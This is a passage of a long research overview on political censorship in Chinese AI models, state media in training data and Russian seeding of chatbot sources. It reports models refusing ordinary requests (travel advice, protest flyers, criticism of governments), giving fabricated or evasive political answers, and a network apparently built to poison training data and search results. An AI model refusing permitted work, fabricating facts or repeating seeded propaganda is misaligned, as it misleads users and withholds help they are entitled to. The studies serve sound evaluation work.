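
1. It samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then filters all the data it has kept.
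2. It compiles at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks to socialist values, and updates them weekly.
3. It writes at least 2,000 test questions and puts at least 1,000 of them, chosen at random, to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
4. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, then tries at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.

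Some of the questions a model should answer are about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything about China. The model has to answer many such questions acceptably, which gives developers a reason to train it to give the official position as well as to refuse.

Political questions could be a small part of the main test. Only three of the 31 risks are plainly political: subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each risk, so a bank of 2,000 questions could have as few as 150 on these three. A model could fail all 150 and still score 92.5%. It is harder to pass the refusal test while failing the political questions. In a bank of 500 questions that a model should refuse, at least 60 must cover these three risks, so a model that answered all 60 would refuse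 at most 88%.

The Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Pan and Xu, reports that special CAC teams also audited models, with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions. It is less clear how strictly officials enforce the other requirements. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, questions whether its stricter measures are enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how often they update their models.

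The standard applies its 90% pass mark to what the model produces directly, before any other processing. A filter in the company's app would not be enough, so the developer has to change the weights, and anyone who downloads them, including users abroad, gets the change too. The standard can't explain the behaviour of DeepSeek-R1, which came out earlier, in January 2025, but it gives developers of newer models a strong reason to build the restrictions into the weights.

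### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

On 30 April 2025 the CAC announced a three-month, two-phase campaign against the abuse of AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China deployed special campaign “Clear and Bright”*. By 20 June it had dealt with more than 3,500 products, removed 960,000 items and closed 3,700 accounts, according to *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025), by the state news agency Xinhua. Most of the abuses Xinhua describes are deepfakes, cloned voices and missing labels on AI-generated content. Other governments worry about these too, so the totals are weak evidence about political censorship.

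A CAC account of the campaign in Beijing, which Pan and Xu quote, is much more revealing because it names companies and describes changes to their training data and filters. It reports that the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for collecting text from the web. It also reports that 360 and DeepInsight Technology improved their models' accuracy at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content". The account does not show how any model's answers changed, which is the evidence still needed to establish cause.

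In 2026 the government added rules for services that imitate human interaction, such as AI companions. One such service was among the 133 that filed in September and October. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, describes the regulatory system as largely complete with the addition of these rules.

The CAC also began a four-month campaign on 30 April 2026. Its targets included disinformation, harm to children, distorted versions of literary classics and low-grade "digital swill", according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). Officials planned to examine large models' registration, safety reviews and training data. The campaign removed or penalised more than 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps, according to the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), an AI-written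 entry in the organisation's incident monitor. Again, the totals don't separate political speech from fraud or violence.

### What nine models did with 145 questions

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones. The Chinese models were Baichuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, all from 2023, and DeepSeek, which they tested in 2025. The American ones were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Meta's Llama 2, all from 2023, and GPT-4o, tested in 2025.

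Their 145 questions about Chinese politics came from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages the government had blocked individually. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations, in random order, although they could not complete all 100 with Ernie Bot. They counted a short reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I am unable". This method agreed with other assessments more than 90% of the time.

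When prompted in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. CEIAS summarises the Chinese range as 30% to 60%, which leaves out ChatGLM and makes the Chinese models look more alike than they were. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

Some answers were completely wrong. Pan and Xu sort these into three kinds:

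- Refutation disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist, and added that China was governed by law.
- Avoidance leaves out the essential fact. A model described the government's management of the internet as creating "a clean space" and did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.
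- Fabrication replaces the truth with something invented. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, but the figure for both Baichuan and ChatGLM was 8.32%, within the American models' range of 6% to 10%. Baichuan's figure may understate how often its answers were wrong, because it refused so often. If the percentage covers all its responses, including refusals, about a fifth of the answers it did give were completely wrong. Models also invent facts when they have seen little text on a subject, so not every false answer comes from censorship. The story about Liu could be such an invention, though censorship may be why the model had seen so little text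 on the subject.

Fabricated and evasive answers can do more harm than refusals because users may not recognize them as such. Censorship can also affect answers to non-political questions. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

### Other explanations for the gap

Censored training text can explain only part of the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu found that models refused more in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between the two countries' models.

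Weak engineering is also an unlikely explanation, because the gap narrowed on 30 questions about less sensitive subjects, such as regulations and historical events that people in China can discuss publicly. Customers' preferences are harder to rule out, since a company might produce the same pattern if its customers disliked political controversy.

The comparison between languages tests the training-data explanation better than the less sensitive questions do. Pan and Xu chose those questions partly by checking that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information about them. The Chinese web therefore has text on these subjects, and a model trained on it should answer these questions better than sensitive ones even if its developer never taught it to refuse.

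ChatGLM, the only Chinese model that predated the 2023 rules, refused far less than the others. Pan and Xu accept that its origin in academic research could explain the difference. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) later found that GLM-4-9B, which the same developer released in 2024, after the rules took effect, gave mostly factual answers to politically sensitive questions in Chinese. ChatGLM's low refusal rate may therefore have more to do with its developer than its release date.

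Pan and Xu caution that none of this proves causation, because they did not observe one model before and after an order. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current products.

### What later evaluations found

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2025. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models. The test used 190 open questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

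DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The ratio sounds worse than these percentages because most of V3.1's answers did not repeat the talking points in either language. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, nevertheless said the whole evaluation showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

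In a later test with more questions, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the talking points, much like those of the most restricted DeepSeek model. The figure for Moonshot's model was 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warns against comparing these scores with the earlier ones because the questions changed. The scores also can't be compared with Pan and Xu's refusal rates, because a model can refuse to answer without agreeing with any talking points.

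The restrictions did not disappear as Chinese models improved. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it reported results only for capabilities and costs, but *InfoOps Bench* covers the political behaviour of that generation. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless political requests but only 18% of requests involving factually grounded criticism of China. Compliance dropped by 55 points for V4 Pro and 64 for Kimi K3, while ten of the 19 models tested dropped by less than 10 points.

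*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models refused requests for help organising people substantially more often than requests to express a political view, even when the activity was lawful, peaceful and supportive of the government. They also refused 42% of anti-government requests that had little potential to mobilise anyone. The models probably did not mistake these requests for attempts to mobilise people. When asked to classify political criticism of this kind, the three models that completed the task correctly labelled it non-mobilising 95% of the time.

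This resembles how China has censored social media. In 2013, Pan and two colleagues reported that censors tolerated much criticism of the government but removed posts that could lead to collective action. The resemblance is good circumstantial evidence that official priorities shape the models, and Article 17 refers to "social mobilization". The 42% figure shows that the models also restrict plain criticism.

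Models that interpret pictures are also moving from refusing to discuss such subjects to giving state-aligned accounts of them, according to *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026). Researchers who counted only refusals would mistake this change for progress.

### Questions about other countries

Most studies of Chinese models use questions about China. In April 2026, CEIAS instead asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 other countries and Taiwan, on subjects ranging from food to human rights. It sent the questions through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts.

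When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 started with Australia and then praised China's peaceful development "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China". The subject of a question affected the use of such language more than the relationship between Beijing and the country in question. Questions on opposition, human rights and press freedom often produced official Chinese phrases, while questions on food and geography rarely did.

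CEIAS had Anthropic's Claude score each answer from 0 to 3 for irrelevant content about China. The table shows how often each model's answers scored 2, meaning this content displaced a substantial part of the answer, or 3, meaning it displaced nearly all of it.

| Model | Ten most affected topics, in English | Same topics, in Chinese | All questions about Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% | 87.5% |
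| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 14% | 14% | 97.5% |

The first two columns exclude Taiwan as a country and cover the topics with the worst results. Across all topics in English, CEIAS flagged 551 of 5,760 answers, just under 10%.

Mentioning Taiwan triggered the restrictions even when the question was trivial. Qwen began an answer about Taiwan's cuisine by stating that the island is an inalienable part of China. When asked in English for another country's policy on Taiwan, it gave a flawed answer 86% of the time. That question probably accounts for more than half of Qwen's 14% in the first column. On most other subjects, Qwen kept to the country it was asked about.

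Switching to Chinese had a larger effect in the CEIAS experiment than Pan and Xu's results would suggest. There are at least two plausible reasons. Chinese text about topics such as Mongolia's foreign relations may consist largely of official statements, which the models would learn to imitate. Developers may also train their models more strictly to avoid prohibited content in Chinese, the language of the users the rules protect. CEIAS did not test any American models, so its experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

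CEIAS attributes the diversions to China's rules. That explanation fits the pattern, but the evidence does not establish it. CEIAS asked each question only once in each language and used Claude, a competitor's model, to score the answers. OpenRouter's hosts may also have added instructions or altered the models. CEIAS acknowledges these limits and notes that the same question can get a different answer through another service.

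### How much Chinese models differ

A few examples can give a very misleading picture of how often a Chinese model refuses politically sensitive questions, so rankings of these models are less stable than they look. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compared 46 models' refusal rates on such questions with their rates on similar questions about other subjects. With eight questions of each kind, Kimi K2's refusal rate was 88 percentage points higher on the sensitive ones. With 32 of each, the gap was 9 points. For one version of DeepSeek V3, the gap fell from 75 points to slightly below zero.

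The larger test still found selective refusals mainly in Chinese models. Some refused every version of a question about Tiananmen Square, even a plain one about what happened there. Microsoft's Phi-4 instead refused more often as the requests became more extreme. Its pattern fits a safety rule aimed at harmful requests, whereas the Chinese pattern suggests that the subject itself is forbidden.

Human reviewers also read 128 Chinese-language answers from four models. The answers from Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 were mostly propaganda, while those from GLM-4-9B were mostly factual. Developers under the same national rules have therefore produced models that behave very differently.

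The GLM models have shown comparatively little restriction in three separate tests, but GLM-5's 62% in Chinese shows that this depends on the language. Qwen gave propaganda in answers about China, yet it was the least likely to bring China into Chinese-language answers about other countries. These differences fit better with companies interpreting broad rules for themselves, perhaps with different training data and tolerance for risk, than with the government dictating every answer.

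The Chinese script used in a question can also affect how a model answers. According to *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Kimi K3 passed all ten first-stage questions of one benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty when they were in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, but only one when they were in the simplified characters used on the mainland.

### In the weights or in the app?

DeepSeek restricts R1 in both places. Lin explains that filters on the company's servers monitor questions and answers in its official app, and can interrupt or overwrite a reply about Tiananmen or Taiwan. Other companies have similar controls. In the *InfoOps Bench* test, Moonshot's own service blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before Kimi K3 could answer. Pan and Xu saw Baidu's Ernie Bot end a conversation and erase it from the user's history. The national standard requires companies to consider a user's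 record as well, and to suspend service after repeated prohibited requests.

None of these controls comes with a downloaded model, but R1's trained behaviour does. *R1dacted* (2025), by Naseh and colleagues, found censorship in copies of R1 running on the researchers' own computers. The researchers also put 10,030 questions that R1 had censored to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored only about 13% of them, which suggests that DeepSeek added many of the restrictions during R1's later training. The comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because the researchers used only questions that R1 was already known to censor.

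R1 also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so readers can see some of what it leaves out of the answer. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara examined 99 heavily censored topics. For nearly all of them, more of the relevant keywords appeared in the reasoning than in the final answer. Some of that gap may be harmless, since reasoning often repeats the words of a question. But a model that mentions a sensitive fact in its reasoning and then omits it from the answer has not simply failed to learn it, which is evidence that gaps in the training data don't explain every omission.

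*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified features inside DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 linked to agreement with Chinese government positions.

Outsiders can make these checks only because the weights are open. With a closed model, they see only the final reply, so they can't tell whether the developer trained the model to refuse or a filter blocked its answer.

### When foreign companies host or adapt the models

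TechRepublic reports that the restrictions in CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation appeared to be in the model itself. In principle, an unmodified copy hosted by an American company should behave in much the same way.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found an exception in a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon. On 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, R1's answers differed markedly from those of several comparison models, but the Amazon copy's answers did not. On 100 sensitive questions about the United States, both copies of R1 answered much like the other models. Amazon may have run its copy with different instructions or settings, or changed it in some other way. The result doesn't contradict *R1dacted*, but it shows that a model's name is not enough to predict how a hosted version will answer.

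A model built on a Chinese one can inherit its restrictions, as models distilled from R1 did. Pan and Xu also mention concerns about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Alibaba's Qwen.

Political training might affect programming too. According to CEIAS, the American security company CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. Adding a politically sensitive detail, such as that the code was for use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50%. If that is a relative increase, the rate would reach about 28%. The cause could be an accident of training rather than sabotage, but either would matter to a company that uses the code.

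## Can a state shape models built in other countries?

A government that controls its country's media can shape models built abroad, probably without meaning to, because foreign developers train on text that it has scripted or censored. The evidence is strongest for China. American models describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English, and an experiment has shown that training on Chinese state news can produce such a slant. In another test, mostly of American models, the models were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise a government if it punishes such criticism, though the cause is unknown. Russian websites publish millions of articles that seem intended for chatbots rather than people. Estimates of how often chatbots repeat the sites' claims range from 5% to 33%.

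### Scripted news in training data

The main evidence comes from *State media control influences large language models*, six linked studies by Waight, Yang and colleagues that appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. The team started with two collections of Chinese state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

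The researchers looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training language models. They counted a page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article. About 3.1 million of the 189 million pages (1.64%) matched. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

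Most matching pages contained copied passages rather than whole articles. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that barely qualified as matches. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, and the other 95%. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer that removed every official Chinese website from its training data would still keep most of the official wording.

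Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team's summary for general readers, says that state-produced news is 41 times as common in such data as Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure compares news passages copied anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's site. In a fairer comparison, the team searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way and found that state-coordinated media was 12 times as common.

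OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of that data in the models' answers. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web pages.

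The models had probably seen the official wording many times. Official language is formulaic, which could make it easy to guess, but these state phrases were harder to guess than the ordinary ones. In a large sample of web text, only 6% of the state phrases' openings had a single continuation, compared with 44% for the ordinary phrases. Neither of these first two studies shows that this exposure changed what the models say about politics.

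### An experiment with Llama 2

Only one of the six studies changed a model's training data, so it provides the most direct evidence of cause. Waight and colleagues continued pre-training three copies of Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese. They trained the first copy on scripted news and the second on other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. They trained the third on ordinary Chinese web pages. All three then had the same training in following instructions, mostly in English.

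The team asked each copy 144 questions about China, in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether the copy's answer or the original model's was more favourable to China. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the copy gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Training on the other newspaper articles or the web pages also made answers more favourable, but less so. Some of the effect therefore came from training on Chinese text of any kind, and the scripted articles added to it.

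Training on the scripted articles completely changed some answers. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on ordinary web pages both answered that it is. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is "a democratic country". The training also affected answers in Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles. It had less effect on answers in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese.

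The experiment shows that scripted news can shift a model, but it doesn't show how far such news has shifted commercial models. The 80% figure is how often an answer was more favourable, so a slightly warmer phrase counts as much as a denial that China is an autocracy. Llama 2 was also trained on little other Chinese text that could balance the articles, and the articles came late in training, when new examples tend to have more influence. The effect shrank when the researchers translated the instruction training into Chinese, which suggests that a developer's normal post-training could weaken it. However, they got similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

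### The same questions in Chinese and English

If scripted news has affected commercial models, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. In November 2023 the team asked GPT-3.5 70 questions about China and 191 about other subjects in both languages. Nine research assistants compared each pair of answers after translation into a single language, so they did not know which question had been asked in Chinese. On average, 75.3% of them found the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China. The figure for other subjects was 52.8%, about what guessing would produce.

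The researchers used AI judges to extend the test to more models. The answer to the Chinese-language question was more favourable to China 69% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. The figures were 73% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o. Since the more capable model had the wider gap in both families, better engineering alone seems unlikely to close it.

In these tests, the researchers changed only the language of the question, so language caused the difference in the answers. They did not change the training data, so the tests don't show why language matters. Chinese people may simply write more warmly about their own country, whether or not the state tells them what to write.

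Questions about Russia and North Korea help to separate these explanations. Several models were also more favourable to those two governments in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. Ordinary patriotism would not lead Chinese writers to favour North Korea, but newspapers that follow Beijing's foreign policy might do so.

The gap also appeared with questions from real people. The team used 822 Chinese messages to ChatGPT that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and 130 similar questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites. Only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in the ChatGPT collection began with a message about Chinese politics. Nearly half of those messages asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, so a slanted answer could reach people other than the user.

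### Press freedom in 37 countries

In the last study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside China. They covered 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Turkey and Denmark, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. This threshold excludes languages spoken in many countries, such as Spanish, because no single government controls most of what people write in them. They asked about 134 questions on each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language.

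Models answered more favourably in the national language in countries where the press was less free. Claude 3 Sonnet's answer in the national language was the more favourable one 75% of the time in the group of countries with the least press freedom and 54% of the time in the group with the most, according to *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

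This study is correlational, and countries without press freedom differ from the others in many ways. Turkmen and Tajik, for example, have far less text online than Italian or Japanese, and a model may give blander, more positive answers in a language it handles badly. The researchers checked for this by asking about the United States and China in all 37 languages. The pattern mostly disappeared, so general blandness is not a good explanation. Answers about China were still somewhat more positive in the languages of less free countries.

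The measurements are also rough. The press freedom index from the campaign group Reporters Without Borders covers journalists' safety and finances as well as government control, and it puts India in the same bottom group as Turkmenistan. However, separate measures of censorship and propaganda gave similar results. The AI judge was asked about favourability to the country, but about an eighth of the questions concerned opposition politicians, so a favourable answer is not always a pro-government one.

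### Newer models

By the time the paper appeared, the companies had essentially retired the models in it. Messing, one of the paper's seven authors, led a replication on 2026 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The correlation between press freedom and favourability was −0.89, where −1 would mean that favourability fell in a straight line as press freedom rose. Press freedom therefore statistically accounts for about 79% of the variation in favourability between countries (0.89 squared). The figure is this high partly because each country's score averages well over a hundred questions, which removes most of the noise, so it does not show that press freedom predicts any single answer as well.

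Unlike the original, the replication includes China in its chart as a reference point, according to the project's *Cross-National Audit* page. This explains why some accounts mention 38 countries. Another difference is that the team dropped every question that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so the models' scores rest on different sets of questions. The exclusions are very unlikely to have created the pattern, since GPT-5.5 refused so few questions and still shows it clearly in the chart that Good Authority printed.

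All nine current models were also more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. But the size of that gap does not reliably show which model is most favourable overall. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers were judged more favourable in only 59% of the comparisons, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. *Model Audit*, another page from the project, reports that the model described China's political system in English as "whole-process people's democracy", an official slogan.

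The team therefore also compared the models with each other in the same language. In *Cross-Model Audit*, two AI judges chose between the answers in each pair, and a Bradley–Terry model, which works much like a chess rating system, turned their choices into a ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first for favourability to China in both languages. Its odds of giving the more favourable answer were about 40 times the average model's, so its answer would be judged more favourable in about 98% of comparisons with an average model. One judge was an older DeepSeek model, but the other came from OpenAI.

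V4 Pro probably ranked first because of DeepSeek's own training under Chinese rules, as the American models also learned from the Chinese web but ranked lower. Similarly, the original paper found DeepSeek-R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of questions, a wider gap than switching languages produced in any of the American models. Having a Chinese developer appears to affect a model's answers about China more than Chinese text does.

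Messing also reports that newer models have memorised far more state-coordinated phrases. Some of that increase may come from changes in the test. *Memorization Evidence* says that the newer models were told to continue the text without comment and were allowed to write replies four times as long. The team searched the whole reply for a match, so longer replies gave more chances to find one. Comparing official and ordinary phrases within each model is more reliable, and the newer models still completed official phrases at least as often as ordinary ones.

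### Is English a neutral baseline?

Most of these results are measured against the English answer, but English text has its own slant. Much of it comes from American media, companies and officials. DeepLearning.AI's article notes that earlier research, which mostly used English questions, found models biased towards the values of rich Western democracies. A gap between the Chinese and English answers could mean that the Chinese one is too favourable to Beijing, that the English one is too harsh, or both.

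The objection is right that the gap between languages cannot show which answer is closer to the truth. Facts can sometimes settle that, as when one of the Llama copies produced the false claim that China has a multi-party electoral system. But there is no neutral answer to whether Xi Jinping is a good leader, so there is no baseline for measuring a slant.

The objection is weaker against the claim that state media have an effect. The Llama experiment compared the same model's answers in Chinese before and after training, so it did not use English as its standard. In the comparison of 37 countries, if English text were equally harsh about every country, it would raise all their scores and could not by itself produce a link with press freedom. To explain that link, English text would have to be harsher about countries with little press freedom. That is plausible, since English-language newspapers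 have more reason to criticise the government of Turkmenistan than that of Denmark.

Waight and colleagues tested this possibility by replacing English with Spanish and then with Chinese, using 30% of the questions. The pattern held for all four models with Spanish as the standard, and for all but Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. Chinese is the harder test because Spanish-language media may share many of the attitudes of English-language media. American or Western narratives in English text therefore cannot explain the whole pattern, though they may well widen the gaps.

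The same method could easily miss American influence. Models that learn mostly from English may carry its associations into every other language. A slant that appears equally in English and Chinese answers cancels out when researchers compare them. The lack of a clear language gap in answers about the United States could therefore mean that American narratives have little effect, or that they affect answers in both languages. The six studies don't show that Chinese influence on these models is larger than American influence.

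American narratives can also come from sources other than the American government, and a slant learned from patriotic newspapers is not in itself state influence. Most people would welcome some kinds of official influence, such as health advice. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that this advice shapes models' answers too.

### Refusals to criticise rulers

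A foreign government's preferences can also show up in what a model refuses to write. The Oversight Board tested this in March 2026 with ten models from six developers, all American except DeepSeek. It compared five countries that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The requests were in English and came from a computer in Australia, so nothing suggested that the user was subject to Thai or Chinese law.

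The Board used seven kinds of request, aimed at four targets in each place, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, and repeated each request five times. The widely reported result, 34% refusals for the restrictive countries against 14% for the permissive ones, comes from only two of the seven kinds, requests for a protest flyer and for a satirical limerick. Models refused requests for a yes-or-no opinion 41% of the time in both groups. They refused almost all requests to justify or joke about violence, whichever country was involved.

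The averages hide large differences between models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The other two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, refused often in both groups. Google's Gemini 3 Flash never refused these requests, while its Gemini 3 Pro refused almost a third of those about restrictive countries. A developer can therefore train a model on web data without producing such refusals, whether or not it intends to avoid them.

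The averages include two DeepSeek models, and a Chinese developer's refusals about China are not evidence of foreign influence. Excluding those models changes the averages only a little, to about 34% and 16%.

Local law does not predict the refusals very well. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer the Board requested against President Erdoğan, although Turkey is one of the restrictive countries. Taiwan protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. One possible explanation is that the model treats Taiwan as a delicate subject because of its dispute with Beijing, which would be a more indirect form of Chinese influence.

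Concern for users' safety is another possible cause. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57% of the answers mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries. Most models also refused flyers more often than limericks, and a flyer is more likely to get someone arrested. A model that is cautious for this reason is not obeying the King of Thailand, but Thai law has still affected what it writes. The caution does little to help someone organising a protest in Brisbane, the Board's example.

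The test was small for such broad conclusions. After allowing for differences between models and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive countries, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 27. Ten hand-picked places cannot represent the world, and other wordings might give different results. The Board found no order from any government, but it examined only the models' answers and so could not identify the cause.

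### Russian articles written for chatbots

Good Authority says there is no evidence that governments tried to influence language models in the past, but Russia may be an exception. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Riddle reports that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, found that the network publishes about three million articles a year and has almost no genuine readers. The group concluded that the articles are meant for machines, a tactic that researchers call "LLM grooming". The low readership fits that conclusion, but it would also fit a contractor publishing in bulk to justify a budget.

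Such articles can reach a chatbot through its training data or through a web search it makes while answering. A company can stop them from arriving through search by blocking the websites.

The high estimate comes from *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In the audit, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder, the test used 15 false stories that the network spread between April 2022 and February 2025.

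The low estimate comes from *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. Working from Manchester and Bern on 22 April 2025, its researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, repeating them to get 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8%, linked to Pravda websites, and just four of those used the links to support a false claim. The reported rates imply that Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, so the average depends heavily on which chatbots a study includes.

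The two studies also used different questions. NewsGuard tested only stories from the network, while the later study took five questions from NewsGuard and added five about obscure Pravda stories and three about well-known falsehoods that reputable media had already debunked. Its researchers say that NewsGuard worded its questions to get around safety filters and counted some answers even though they had flagged the claim as disinformation. They could not fully check this because NewsGuard did not publish all its questions or its rules for scoring answers. UTS (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, describes an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's stories as false. By then the chatbots could find fact-checks of both.

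The smaller study is more transparent, so its figure deserves more weight, but 13 questions are too few for a precise estimate. Neither percentage measures how often ordinary users encounter Russian propaganda, because in both studies the researchers asked about claims they already knew to be false.

The 34 links to Pravda sites appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions, such as ones about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers attribute the links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, rather than to successful grooming. Both explanations can be true, because a network that publishes millions of articles will be the only source on many obscure subjects, including stories it invents. The evidence counts against a general shift in chatbots' answers about Russia, but not against seeding that works on obscure subjects.

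State media also have an advantage that doesn't depend on deception. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, points out that their sites are free to read, while many large Western outlets charge readers or block AI companies' crawlers. Chatbots therefore often send people to state media. In July 2026, Nilsson-Julien reported new research in which chatbots still cited Russian propaganda from an outlet under EU sanctions (*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*).

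There is less evidence that Russian seeding has reached models' weights. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, searched Common Crawl, the web archive that supplies much of the text in open training sets. It found 37 articles from the English Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, which is still only one in every 50,000 pages of a single monthly crawl.

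The lab then tested whether a large Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, could complete known propaganda from its opening sentence. The model reproduced an article by the state broadcaster RT about American "biolabs" in Ukraine almost word for word. It could not reproduce anything from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Meta's filters may have removed them. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test could not show whether newer models have learned from those articles.

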